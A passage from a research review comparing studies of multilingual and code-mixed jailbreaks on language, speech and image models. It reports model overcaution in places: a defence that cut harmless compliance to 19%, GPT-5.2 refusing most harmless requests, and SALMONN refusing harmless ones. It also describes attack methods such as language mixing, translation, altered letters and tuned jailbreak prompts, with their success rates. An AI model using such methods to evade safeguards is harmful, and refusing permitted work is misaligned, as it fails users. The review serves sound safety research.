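| SALMONN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Voxtral Small | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Average | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language added only 0.6 points on average, and it lowered the rate on three of the nine models. Language pairs without English added 4.5 points and raised the rate on eight.

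The paper reports that refusals fell significantly for the pairs without English (p = 0.012, using a test that ranks the changes across the nine models). The same test on the jailbreak rates gives p of about 0.13, because SALMONN's rate fell by more than any other model's rose. But SALMONN's result is weak evidence about mixing, because the model could transcribe almost no speech correctly and refused 62% of the harmless requests in a single language. Without SALMONN, the jailbreak rate rises by an average of 6.9 points.

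A bigger problem is that the one-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest rate, while most of the pairs contain no English. The other four languages averaged at most 20.5%, which would be their average if plain English had drawn no harmful answers. The true gain from mixing two of those four is therefore between 0.4 and 4.5 points, or between 3.0 and 6.9 without SALMONN.

By the same arithmetic, if English alone succeeded less than about 14% of the time, the English mixtures succeeded less often on average than the other languages did alone. That seems quite likely, since the paper's abstract lists plain non-English speech among the inputs with the highest success rates.

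### Misunderstanding the request and failing to refuse it

The harmless requests went through the same process of translation, mixing and recording, so they show how much understanding the mixtures cost. These are averages over the nine models:

| Request and response | One language | English and another | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
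| Harmful, deflected | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful, jailbreak | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| Harmless, carried out | 70.9% | 67.6% | 55.7% |
| Harmless, deflected | 4.6% | 7.4% | 16.7% |

Refusals of harmful requests fell by 11.8 points for language pairs without English. Deflections account for 7.3 of those points and jailbreaks for the other 4.5, so most of the lost refusals became answers useless to an attacker. Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern with typed mixtures.

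The researchers argue that misunderstanding can't explain the extra jailbreaks. A model that misunderstands a request will answer off topic, which should lower the jailbreak rate, but the rate rose. This is a good argument against a complete failure to understand, but a weaker one against a partial failure, in which the model recognizes the topic but misses the word that should have triggered a refusal.

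Another of their experiments suggests that the models partly misunderstand the requests. When they added meaningless invented words to the recordings, the jailbreak rate rose even for requests in one language, from 16.4% to 23.6% at the highest density of such words. The gap between requests in one language and those mixing two languages other than English shrank to 1.9 percentage points. The researchers think the models stop recognising the sensitive terms but keep enough context to comply. If so, anything that makes speech harder to follow, including a second language, might weaken refusals.

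Some of the jailbreaks may also be mislabelled. Two people relabelled a sample of the answers, and in 23 of the 120 comparisons where GPT-4.1 had recorded a jailbreak, the person recorded a deflection. GPT-4.1's labels matched the human labels 88% of the time on one-language requests but only 77% on the pairs without English. These errors could matter a good deal because the rise is under 5 points.

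The paper also tested the models on spoken maths problems, transcription and topic classification. Voxtral solved 73% of the maths problems and had the highest jailbreak rate, while Gemini solved 98% and had the lowest, so understanding speech well evidently doesn't make a model safe. But these tests used one language at a time, so they can't show how well a model understood mixed-language prompts. Voxtral also answered nearly half the harmful requests when they weren't mixed, so its main problem is that it refuses too few harmful requests in general.

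*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures more directly, though it used no mixed speech. Its judge gave harmless answers a separate label, "safe by accident", when the model had misunderstood the request. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of the eight models tested, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only by accident. A model like that could become more dangerous as it gets better at understanding speech, unless it also gets better at refusing harmful requests.

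*SpeechJBB* also tested a defence that instructed the models to work out silently what an unclear or mixed request meant in English, check its intent and only then respond. Across all the recordings, the average jailbreak rate fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, but the share of harmless requests that the models carried out fell from 64% to 19%. GPT-4o refused 89% of the harmless requests.

### What speech itself might add

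*SpeechJBB* has no typed condition, so its results can't show whether the same language mixture is a more effective jailbreak when spoken. The evidence from single-language speech is inconsistent. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, tested five open models and found that German requests succeeded 3.9% of the time when typed and 12.3% when spoken. Success rates for spoken requests were about 2 percentage points higher than for typed ones in Spanish and Italian, and slightly lower in English.

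Savoldi and colleagues used recordings of real people and also got more harmful or borderline answers from speech, mainly on open models. However, their spoken requests had a different form, with the harmful part spoken and a follow-up question typed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested assistants that also receive video, found that most models showed better safety understanding with typed queries than with synthetic speech.

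By contrast, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *VoxSafeBench* that refusals carried over from text to speech with little loss in English and Chinese. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in English text and 92.1% in clean audio. Perhaps speech weakens refusals only slightly in the languages with the most safety training and more in others, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish that. Typing the 1,000 harmful mixed sentences from *SpeechJBB* into the same models would test this much better.

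There is reason to expect some difference between spoken and typed prompts, because words from different languages can sound alike. The German "nein" ("no") sounds almost exactly like the English "nine". Spelling distinguishes them in a typed message, but a listener has to infer the language from the surrounding words, which is harder when those words are mixed too. *SpeechJBB* reports recognition errors only for its one-language recordings, where an automatic recogniser got 2% to 7% of the words wrong, so it is unclear how intelligible the mixed recordings were.

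Accent is another possible cause. Roh and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial accent in English. The average jailbreak rate was 2.5% for voices trained on accented English and 11.4% for voices built for another language and made to read English text. The second method resembles the way *SpeechJBB* produced its embedded words, so part of its effect could come from odd pronunciation. The two groups covered different accents, so the comparison is rough. But Savoldi and colleagues found that speech from real non-native speakers of English made a negligible or insignificant difference on five of eight models, which also suggests that the synthesiser matters more than the accent. Recordings of bilingual people reading the mixed sentences would help settle this.

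Speech also has no script, so spoken Hindi–English would avoid the spelling and alphabet differences that complicate typed tests. *SpeechJBB* doesn't have this advantage, because all five of its languages use the Latin alphabet.

### Image prompts written by students in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, collected prompts written by people, whereas GPT-4o wrote the *SpeechJBB* mixtures and most of the other experiments also relied on a program or a model. Working with two universities in India and one each in Ghana and Nigeria, they asked students to find prompts that made image generators produce harmful images. The 524 participants submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, from about 20,500 different prompts.

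About 20% of the prompts mixed languages within a sentence. This figure is approximate because the language-identification program that produced it seems to have made mistakes. It listed Japanese and Indonesian among the most frequent languages, which is hard to believe of students in these places. It also found mixing in 42% of the prompts from an earlier online challenge whose participants were mostly North American.

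To see whether mixing gets past safety filters, Rastogi and colleagues translated the non-English parts of the mixed prompts into English and ran both versions through two classifiers. One was ShieldGemma, a Google safety model, and the other was Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Song and colleagues had used:

| Classifier | Passed both | Flagged only the English version | Flagged only the mixed version | Flagged both |
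|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 92.97% | 2.13% | 1.57% | 3.33% |
| Perspective API | 74.10% | 5.27% | 4.97% | 15.66% |

The paper emphasises the third column. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% passed in their mixed form. For Perspective API, the share was 25%. Those figures matter to a user who wants to retry a blocked English prompt.

But nearly as many prompts were flagged only when mixed. Mixing lowered the share flagged by only 0.6 points on ShieldGemma, from 5.5% to 4.9%, and by 0.3 points on Perspective API. If the test covered all the mixed prompts, roughly 4,100, the ShieldGemma difference would be borderline (p of about 0.07) and the Perspective API difference could easily be chance. One prompt that ShieldGemma or Perspective API flagged only when mixed asked for a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope. Mixing seems to have made the filters less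 predictable more than it made them lenient, much as rewording did in Zhou and colleagues' August study.

A flag also doesn't prove that a prompt was harmful. The organisers had steered the students towards prompts that look innocent but produce harmful images, so a text filter that passes one may be classifying the text correctly. Checking the finished image would avoid the language problem, but ShieldGemma 2, a version for images, rated 55.5% of the submitted images safe. It checks only for violence, sexual content and danger, and many of the students' complaints were about stereotypes or religious offence.

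The filter test does not show whether mixing languages makes the image generators themselves less safe. The dataset contains only failures, with no count of the attempts that produced acceptable images. Unlike Aswal and Jaiswal, who tested English versions of their Hindi–English prompts, the researchers did not generate images from English versions for comparison. The seven generators the students used were also fairly old, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2.

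Some failures were unrelated to refusal. A student in Ghana asked for an image of an Ewe surgeon, meaning a member of the Ewe people, performing heart surgery, and got a white man operating on a sheep. The model did not refuse this harmless request, but it misinterpreted "Ewe" as the English word for a female sheep, an error that better refusal training would not fix.

The students' mixtures also look different from the machine-made ones. One published example, which begins "An image of some group of dabbobi in their ranch", has a single Hausa noun ("dabbobi", meaning "animals") in an English sentence. That is far less mixing than in the *SpeechJBB* or CSRT prompts. If plain English words help a system recognise a harmful request, prompts like the students' should get past it less often, which would fit the small net effect on the two filters.

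Even these prompts are not quite everyday language. The training and instructions were in English, the organisers encouraged students to use the languages they normally speak and to write longer prompts, and the universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt. Students may mix languages more or less when trying to break an image generator than when texting a friend. The machine-made mixtures are less natural, but they let researchers compare the same harmful request in each form.

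## Why the studies disagree on how much mixing adds

Three studies tested GPT-4o with typed prompts, and their headline results look incompatible. Mixing languages raised the attack success rate from 13.65% to 26.03% in CSRT and from 0% to as much as 40.34% in Multilingual Blending, but the rate fell from 5.4% to 4.3% in the August study by Zhou and colleagues. A change in the model can't explain the gap between CSRT and Multilingual Blending, because both used the version dated 13 May 2024. The August study does not give a version.

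Much of the disagreement disappears once the results are sorted by the languages in the mixture and the language of the answer:

| Mixture sent to GPT-4o | Answer language | English prompt | Mixed prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with Chinese noun phrases (Zhou and colleagues) | Model's choice | 5.4% | 4.3% | −1.1 |
| English and Chinese (Song and colleagues) | Mixed | 0.00% | 4.17% | +4.2 |
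| About eight languages (Yoo and colleagues) | Model's choice, usually English | 13.65% | 26.03% | +12.4 |
| Three sets of four European languages (Song and colleagues) | English | 0.00% | 10.00–15.97% | +10.0 to +16.0 |
| The same three sets (Song and colleagues) | Mixed | 0.00% | 27.12–31.09% | +27.1 to +31.1 |
| Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic (Song and colleagues) | Mixed | 0.00% | 40.34% | +40.3 |

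Mixing only English and Chinese had little effect in either study that tried it. The gains were also similar when prompts mixed more languages and the model answered in English, at 12.4 points in CSRT and 10 to 16 points in Multilingual Blending. The much higher rates came from also telling the model to answer in the mixture. The 40.34% rate is also the highest of about fifty results and roughly twice their average.

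Some of this agreement may be luck. Both teams also tested the same version of GPT-3.5, and there mixing added 14 points in CSRT but 32 to 37 in Multilingual Blending, even when the answers were in English. Some other difference between the studies must affect the results on that model.

### Requests, composition, judges and answer length

**Requests.** Both studies took requests from MultiJail, which includes some harmless questions, such as which bike locks protect best against theft. Song and colleagues left these questions out, while Yoo and colleagues used all 315 requests. Harmless answers to these questions should shrink the measured effect of mixing, and a judge that mistakes some of the answers for harmful would also raise the measured rate of harmful answers to English prompts. Comparing the two studies on the requests they share would show how much this matters.

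The studies built their mixed-language prompts in different ways. GPT-4o generated the CSRT sentences, a program translated single words for Multilingual Blending, and another program inserted translated noun phrases for the August study. No study used two of these methods to build the same mixture. Yoo and colleagues came closest when they replaced human translations with machine ones, which lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 26.03% to 23.46%.

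However, translation can matter far more than that. When Ifebi and colleagues translated requests repeatedly instead of once, without any mixing, the success rate rose from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya Expanse and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama 3.1. Part of the rise may come from the models misunderstanding the requests, because the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Even so, awkward translation alone raised these rates by more than mixing did in most studies, and word-by-word translation is also very awkward.

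A model that writes the prompts might also refuse or tone down the harmful ones. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate 300 harmful requests into Chinese for their October study, it declined only one. They did not measure whether it toned down any of the others.

In August, Zhou and colleagues suggested that earlier translation studies got higher success rates partly because nobody had checked whether the rewritten requests were still harmful. Their own judge rated the intent as preserved in 94.1% of the mixed prompts. The lack of checks is a weak explanation for mixing, because a request that has lost its harmful meaning should get a harmless answer, which would raise the success rate only if the judge wrongly marked it as harmful. Song and colleagues checked the meaning of their prompts and still got the largest gains on GPT-4o.

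The high English rate in CSRT probably comes from the scoring instructions rather than from using GPT-4o as the judge. For the August study, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore 250 answers that Claude had already judged. Both judges had to look for operationally useful content, and they labelled nearly the same number of answers unsafe, 21 and 19. In CSRT, the judge instead decides whether an answer breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines, which is a much broader test. The August team also tried a keyword detector, which labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe.

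In the October study, changing the judge barely affected the differences between prompts. Nobody has rescored the CSRT or Multilingual Blending answers with a test of usable harm, so it is unclear whether their gains would hold up as well.

**Answer length.** The August study limited answers to 256 tokens, which could have hidden an effect of mixing. While preparing the October study, Zhou and colleagues found that even a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of Gemini's answers. The share varied by 6.8 percentage points between versions of the prompt, and mixed prompts were among those affected. They did not run this check on GPT-4o. But the limit isn't needed to explain the GPT-4o result, because mixing English with Chinese also had little effect in Multilingual Blending, which kept the models' default length settings.

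### Confused answers in the Tiny Aya study

Studies also differ in how they count answers that neither refuse nor help. Cohere Labs Community measured such answers directly on Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model meant for local communities to adapt. Seven volunteers built the test from recent news, because a model may have seen older published tests during training. They generated harmful prompts that mixed English with either Hindi or Romanian, in seven categories including cybercrime, fraud, privacy abuse and hate speech. Native and near-native speakers checked the prompts by hand.

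Most safety tests label each answer harmful or not, but many of Tiny Aya's answers fitted neither label. The team therefore added a third, "confused", for answers such as incoherent text or replies in the wrong language, and had a language model do the sorting:

| Answer from the original model | Share | Under a two-way label |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 66% | Safe |
| Confused | About 30% | Safe |
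| Harmful | About 4% | Unsafe |

With only two labels, the model would therefore be rated 96% safe. The confused answers did no harm, but they are poor evidence of safety, because a later version that reads mixed prompts better will either refuse those requests or answer them. If it refused and answered them in the same proportions as the current model does for prompts it handles clearly, about 6% of all answers would be harmful. If it answered all of them, 34% would be. Cohere Labs Community say they can't predict whether the confused answers will become refusals or harmful answers.

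The volunteers also fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, as someone with a copy of it could do, and its safety got worse after as few as 50 examples. How much worse depended heavily on one training setting, the strength of the small add-on that fine-tuning attaches to the model, so a single fine-tuning run is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is. After fine-tuning in English, 44% to 45% of the answers were confused, so no more than about 56% could have been harmful, however much the training had weakened the model's refusals.

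The study does not show that mixing caused the confusion, because it reports no results for the same requests in English, Hindi or Romanian alone. It also doesn't report the sample size, separate results for the two language pairs or any check of the judge. The team attributes the confusion to the model's multilingual architecture, but an experiment on one model can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of training data or size.

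Confusion on this scale is not unusual. GPT-4o failed the comprehension test on about a third of the CSRT prompts, and deflections rose sharply in *SpeechJBB* when neither spoken language was English. But Song and colleagues read the models' answers and found most of them relevant, possibly because their meaning check had already removed the least intelligible prompts.

Multilingual Blending counts such answers as safe, while Minionese counts them as successful attacks. In their 2023 translation study, Yong and colleagues labelled most of them unclear. But they told annotators to count a reply as a refusal if the model said it didn't understand the language, which they called an "implicit safety mechanism". Because these rules affect 30% of answers, they alone could produce a disagreement as large as the one between CSRT and the August study.

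### Mixed prompts against the best translation

An attacker who can mix languages can also translate the whole request, so the fairer comparison is with the most successful single language that each study tried. In this table, a dash marks a missing comparison:

| Study, model and mixture | English | Best single language | Mixed | Mixed minus best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues, GPT-4o, about eight languages | 13.65% | 21.02% (Javanese) | 26.03% | +5.0 |
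| Yoo and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet, about eight languages | 1.27% | 13.40% (Korean) | 3.18% | −10.2 |
| Song and colleagues, GPT-4o, four European languages, English answers | 0.00% | 5.83% (Greek, Filipino) | 10.00–15.97% | +4.2 to +10.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, August, GPT-4o, Chinese noun phrases | 5.4% | 6.2% (Chinese) | 4.3% | −1.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, August, GPT-4o mini, Chinese noun phrases | 7.6% | 13.5% (Chinese) | 7.3% | −6.2 |
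| Ifebi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, harmful words in Zulu | About 8% (high-resource average) | 100% (Yoruba) | 85% | −15 |
| *SpeechJBB*, average of nine models, pairs without English | — | At most 20.5% (average of four languages) | 20.9% | At least +0.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, October, Mistral Small 4, harmful phrase in Spanish | 11.1% | — | 22.6% | — |
| Aswal and Jaiswal, GPT-4o mini, Hindi–English | 10% | — | 25% | — |
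| Banerjee and colleagues, Phi 4B, average of ten mixtures | 9.19% | — | 67.58% | — |

The Sandwich Attack has no row because Upadhayay and Behzadan did not send the same requests in single languages.

Mixing usually beats English, but its record against translation into a single language is much weaker. The best evidence that it can beat both comes from Multilingual Blending. With answers in English, the three mixtures succeeded on 12, 16 and 19 requests, and the best single language succeeded on 7. Those counts are small, and broken grammar could still explain the difference. In CSRT, mixing's 5-point advantage over Javanese on GPT-4o could be due to chance.

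Phi's gain of 58 points over English is one of the two largest in the table, but there is no result for translated prompts to compare it with. It is also the result most likely to be quoted. *A Two-Way Street*, a survey of mixed-language research, reports that attack success rose from 9% to 69% in Banerjee and colleagues' study. Those figures are for Phi alone, and the average gain on Llama in the same experiment was 21 points.

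Zhou and colleagues could quickly fill one of the gaps by publishing results they left out of the October study's comparisons. They had also translated whole requests into Spanish and Chinese, sent them to all four models and had both judges score the answers. Those results would show whether a Spanish phrase in an English sentence has any effect that a fully Spanish request does not.

### Findings about languages that recur

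In Multilingual Blending and *SpeechJBB*, mixtures without English tended to succeed more often than mixtures with English, and the CSRT results by resource level fit this pattern. None of these comparisons varied only whether English was present, and English was often mixed with other high-resource languages.

Including English words in a prompt also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, harmful answers rose sharply even though English words made up about 40% of every mixture. However, the models were small and had to answer in mixed language.

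Low-resource languages also tend to make mixtures more effective. CSRT, Multilingual Blending and Minionese all report this, but each has a flaw that could produce some of the pattern. CSRT removes English, Multilingual Blending mislabels languages, and Minionese counts confused answers. The older translation studies found an effect in the same direction.

A language's resource level is still a poor guide to how well it works as a jailbreak. When Ifebi and colleagues translated whole requests, Swahili reached 95% on Aya Expanse, but their lowest-resource tier averaged only about 35%. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) translated multi-turn jailbreak conversations into African languages and got fewer harmful answers in Xhosa and Zulu, while Afrikaans came close to English on most models. Yet Zulu was one of the most effective languages in Minionese. Different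 scoring rules may explain some of the conflict over Zulu, but Yong and colleagues counted only on-topic answers and still got past GPT-4 with 53% of their Zulu requests.

The effect of a language also depends on the model. In Banerjee and colleagues' results for the general questions, Russian had the largest rise of the ten languages on Llama, at 47 points, and the smallest on Mistral, at 42. Portuguese had the largest rise on Mistral, at 69 points, but a rise of only 6 on Llama. Across all ten, languages with larger rises on one model tended to have smaller rises on the other, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. Bengali, the only one of the ten that Deng and colleagues grade as low-resource, had an average rise of 42 points, slightly below the overall average of 44.

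The October study also found that the difference between languages depends on the model. Moving the foreign language from the asking phrase to the harmful phrase cut refusals by 11.1 points more in Spanish than in Chinese on Mistral Small 4 and by 5.8 points more on DeepSeek, but by the same amount in both languages on Gemini. A list of the most dangerous languages for one model would therefore be of little use for another.

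### Findings that rest on one study

Only CSRT found that success keeps rising up to ten languages. In Multilingual Blending, the rate levelled off after three or four, and in the October study a third language added almost nothing. A shrinking share of English probably doesn't explain the rise in CSRT. Only a fifth of the two-language sets include English, but it is in the source material for every ten-language prompt, where it supplies about a fifth of the tokens. Success may rise instead because adding languages breaks up the sentence more or loses more of its meaning.

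Multilingual Blending is the only source for the finding that mixtures from several branches of a language family work better than mixtures from one branch. It is also the only source for the separate effect of asking for a mixed answer, though that effect is large and appeared in all three sets of languages. No other team has repeated the test, which would be especially useful for Banerjee and colleagues' models.

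### The share of words that switch

No study has varied the proportion of switched words in harmful requests while holding everything else fixed. Banerjee and colleagues used a 60:40 ratio throughout, and the speech study kept each language between 40% and 60%. *A Two-Way Street* says that safety degrades as mixing increases and cites Jamil and Rafi, but they compared English, mixed and Urdu messages, so the main language changed as well as the amount of mixing.

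In a pilot for the October study, the apparent effect of translating more text depended on how answers were counted. In 53 requests, switching the harmful phrase also switched a qualifying phrase, so it translated two pieces of text, while switching the asking phrase translated one. In another 38 requests, each switch translated one piece. Zhou and colleagues counted a request as unsafe if either of two answers was. By that count, switching the harmful phrase on Gemini produced 13.2 points more unsafe compliance than switching the asking phrase in the 53 requests, but no more in the 38, which suggests an effect of quantity. Using only the first answer, the differences were 5.7 and 7.9 points, which reverses the pattern.

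*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) did vary the level of mixing, but on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and sentiment analysis. It mixed English instructions with Indian languages in Latin letters:

| Model | English | 25% mixing | 50% mixing | 75% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 46.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% |

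Most of the loss in accuracy had already occurred at 25% mixing. If refusals behaved the same way, light mixing would cause most of the drop in refusals, and the exact ratio would matter little. This is only a guess, since solving a problem and refusing a request are different abilities. Repeating the experiment with harmful requests would test it.

Lighter mixtures are worth testing anyway, because they may be closer to what people write. In the Bengali prompts of *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), Latin letters typically made up 18.1% of the text in prompts written in institutional language and 2.9% in those written as formal journalism. These figures don't count English words spelled in Bengali letters, but they are far below the 40% English in Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures.

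The evidence on which words matter seems to conflict. In the October study, switching the harmful phrase into another language usually had a larger effect than switching the asking phrase, most clearly in Spanish. Banerjee and colleagues found that translating the most toxic words had less effect than translating the milder words around them. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed language, attributes the weakness to "lexical dilution", meaning that mixing weakens defences based on keywords. This explanation fits poorly with cases where a model answers harmfully even though the most toxic words are still in English.

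The two experiments may be compatible, because a harmful phrase in the October study contains much more than its most toxic word. Translating the phrase also translates the verb, the object and other details that indicate what the user wants to do. Translating the toxic words and the rest of the phrase separately would show which part weakens the refusal.

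## Whether newer models have closed the gap

A newer model may give fewer harmful answers to mixed-language prompts simply because it refuses more harmful requests in every language. To find out whether the gap between English and mixed prompts has closed, researchers have to send the same requests in both forms to an older and a newer model. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2.

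### The same mixed prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 harmful requests set in African contexts, on subjects such as pension fraud and election disinformation. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests and adapted the place names and institutions. A language model then mixed each translation with English, and bilingual speakers rewrote any result that sounded unnatural. A harmless example of this kind of mixing is "Nitakuja kesho after the meeting" (Swahili and English for "I'll come tomorrow after the meeting").

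GPT-4.1 labelled every answer as a refusal, a jailbreak or a deflection, which here means an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive answer. These are the jailbreak rates, averaged over seven African languages in the last two columns:

| Model | English | Mixed with English | African language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
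| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 21.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 18.9% | 19.8% |

GPT-5.2 is safer than GPT-4o on these mixed prompts because it is safer in general. The rate for mixed prompts fell by 13.8 points between the two models, with a drop in every language, while the English rate fell by 14.3 points. Mixing added only 0.3 points on GPT-4o, so there was almost no gap to close, and it added 0.8 points on GPT-5.2.

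(The paper says that the mixed set leaves out isiXhosa but gives results for it anyway. Dropping that language changes each average by less than half a point.)

These figures may understate the improvement. While collecting the requests, Akinode and colleagues discarded any that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, so the set favours requests that this model is less likely to refuse.

The judge, GPT-4.1, is a bigger worry. On answers to prompts written wholly in African languages, it agreed with the majority of three native speakers only 65% of the time. The native speakers labelled 47.0% of GPT-4o's answers to a sample of 50 prompts as jailbreaks, and 25.7% of GPT-5.2's. They also saw a large improvement, but their initial rate was much higher than the one based on GPT-4.1's labels. The sample may have been unusually difficult. If GPT-4.1 misses harm in African-language answers, it probably misses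 some in answers to mixed prompts too, which would make mixing look less effective than it is.

GPT-5.2 also refused more harmless requests than GPT-4o. On 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench in English, GPT-5.2 refused 72% and GPT-4o refused 45%. Averaged over English and six African languages, the rates were 60.6% and 41.9%. Both models' rates look too high, since the speech models in SpeechJBB carried out about 71% of requests from the same harmless set when the requests were spoken in one language. The published instructions for the judge describe the user's request as harmful, which could have led it to mislabel ordinary answers. Even so, the rise suggests that some of GPT-5.2's extra safety comes from general caution. The harmless set has no mixed-language version, so how often the models refuse harmless mixed prompts is unknown.

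The English words in the mixed prompts seem to have helped the models. GPT-4o refused 53.3% of the requests written wholly in an African language and 63.4% of the mixed ones, while its deflections fell from 20.7% to 12.7%. It apparently understood more of the mixed requests and recognised more of them as harmful.

Better understanding doesn't always make a model safer, though. Grok 3 deflected 50.2% of the requests written wholly in Amharic and gave harmful answers to 13.1%. The newer Grok 4.3 deflected 27.4% but gave harmful answers to 18.4%.

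Another recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, refused nearly every mixed-language request in the October study by Zhou and colleagues. This result is consistent with an improvement over older models, but they did not test an older OpenAI model on the same prompts. OpenAI has since released stronger models than either of these, and neither study shows how those handle mixed-language prompts.

### Translated requests since 2023

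Tests of fully translated requests go back further than tests of mixed-language ones. In 2023, Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to engage with 13.27% of AdvBench's 520 requests by translating them into Bengali. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent AdvBench requests to newer models in ten languages. GPT-4o's highest rate of unsafe answers was 0.77%, in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 1.54%, in Swahili.

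HarmBench was harder, but rates still varied little between languages. GPT-4o's ranged from 3% to 8% and Sonnet 4's from 1.5% to 6%, and English was among Sonnet 4's worst languages. GPT-4o also judged the answers, including its own, whereas Yong and colleagues used human judges. This difference in judging probably can't explain a fall from 13% to under 1%.

The best evidence of a closing gap comes from a second part of TukaBench, which translates JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, a set chosen without using GPT-5.2. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests in English and an average of 15.0% in seven African languages, a gap of 12 points. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 1% and 2.9%, a gap of about 2 points. JailbreakBench is public, so newer models may have been trained on its English requests, but that alone would not explain such a large fall in the African languages.

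GPT-4o's rates in that test were 20% to 22% in Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba but only 9% in Swahili. Atil and colleagues tested Swahili but none of the other three, which may be why they found such a small gap on the same model. Safety training seems to have taken effect in some languages well before others.

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, published in May 2026, translating a single request got harmful answers less than 10% of the time on every model except DeepSeek-V3, which reached 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The paper concludes that recent changes have made translation less effective, but it relies on an unsound comparison with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023.

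But the 83.49% comes from the experiment in which Deng and colleagues added a role-play jailbreak to the translated requests. Translation alone got unsafe answers to 7.94% of the Swahili requests, which is lower than DeepSeek-V3's 13.0%, so a like-for-like comparison of these figures shows no fall in unsafe answers.

These figures are also weak evidence of a rise. The May 2026 study kept only the 47 requests that came through machine translation best, so 13.0% is about six answers. It also tested models released long before it was published, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

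### Attacks that reopen the gap

A model that handles plain translated requests well can still be weaker outside English once an attacker adds something else. Akinode and colleagues also tried an existing attack that replaces some of a prompt's letters with random symbols. It starts with heavy damage to the text and reduces the damage step by step until the model answers. These are the jailbreak rates on the translated JailbreakBench requests, with averages over the seven African languages:

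| Model | English, plain | African languages, plain | English, altered letters | African languages, altered letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15.0% | 7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 2.9% | 5% | 24.4% |

On plain requests, the gap between English and the African languages shrank from 12 points to 2. With altered letters, it shrank only from 28 points to 19. The attack allows up to seven tries at each request, so its rates are higher than those for a single attempt, but that applies equally in English.

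Atil and colleagues found something similar with a jailbreak prompt that other researchers had tuned against GPT-4o. On HarmBench, the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers from 4% to 15% in English, but from 8% to 82% in Bengali. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to none of the English requests, but to 47.5% of the Swahili ones and 45% of the Chinese ones.

The pattern has exceptions. On GPT-4o, the same prompt worked less well in Spanish and Turkish than in English, and a second attack, which rewrites requests as logical formulas, worked about as well in English as in most other languages. Still, these results suggest that models learn to recognise some jailbreaks mainly in English.

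Neither team combined its attack with mixed prompts. Aswal and Jaiswal's results with altered spelling in Hindi–English prompts suggest that the combination might work better than mixing alone, at least on models that can still read the text.

### Models with a large gap

The improvement has been uneven across models, even within one company. On the plain JailbreakBench requests, three models would look about equally safe if tested only in English, but their results differed widely in the African languages. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 2% of requests in English and 4.4% in the African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, went from 2% to an average of 32.1%, and DeepSeek 3.2 went from 0% to 19.3%.

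Differences between companies have also persisted. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tested models across several languages and kinds of input. Jailbreaks succeeded 11.3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.7% on GPT-5, 33.4% on Qwen Omni and 41.2% on Mistral's Pixtral Large. The previous generation of models had ranked in the same order.

Mistral Small 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model are the clearest recent examples of models that have not closed the gap on mixed prompts. All three gave more unsafe answers when Zhou and colleagues put the harmful phrase into Spanish.

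Small open models matter because people keep running them for years. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on 75 HarmBench requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true rates were equal, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 770 tries.

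Requests that included a passage of background text made up a third of the total but produced 24 of the 35 unsafe answers. The extra text may distract the model or give it material to build on, but the cause is hard to determine from only 25 such requests.

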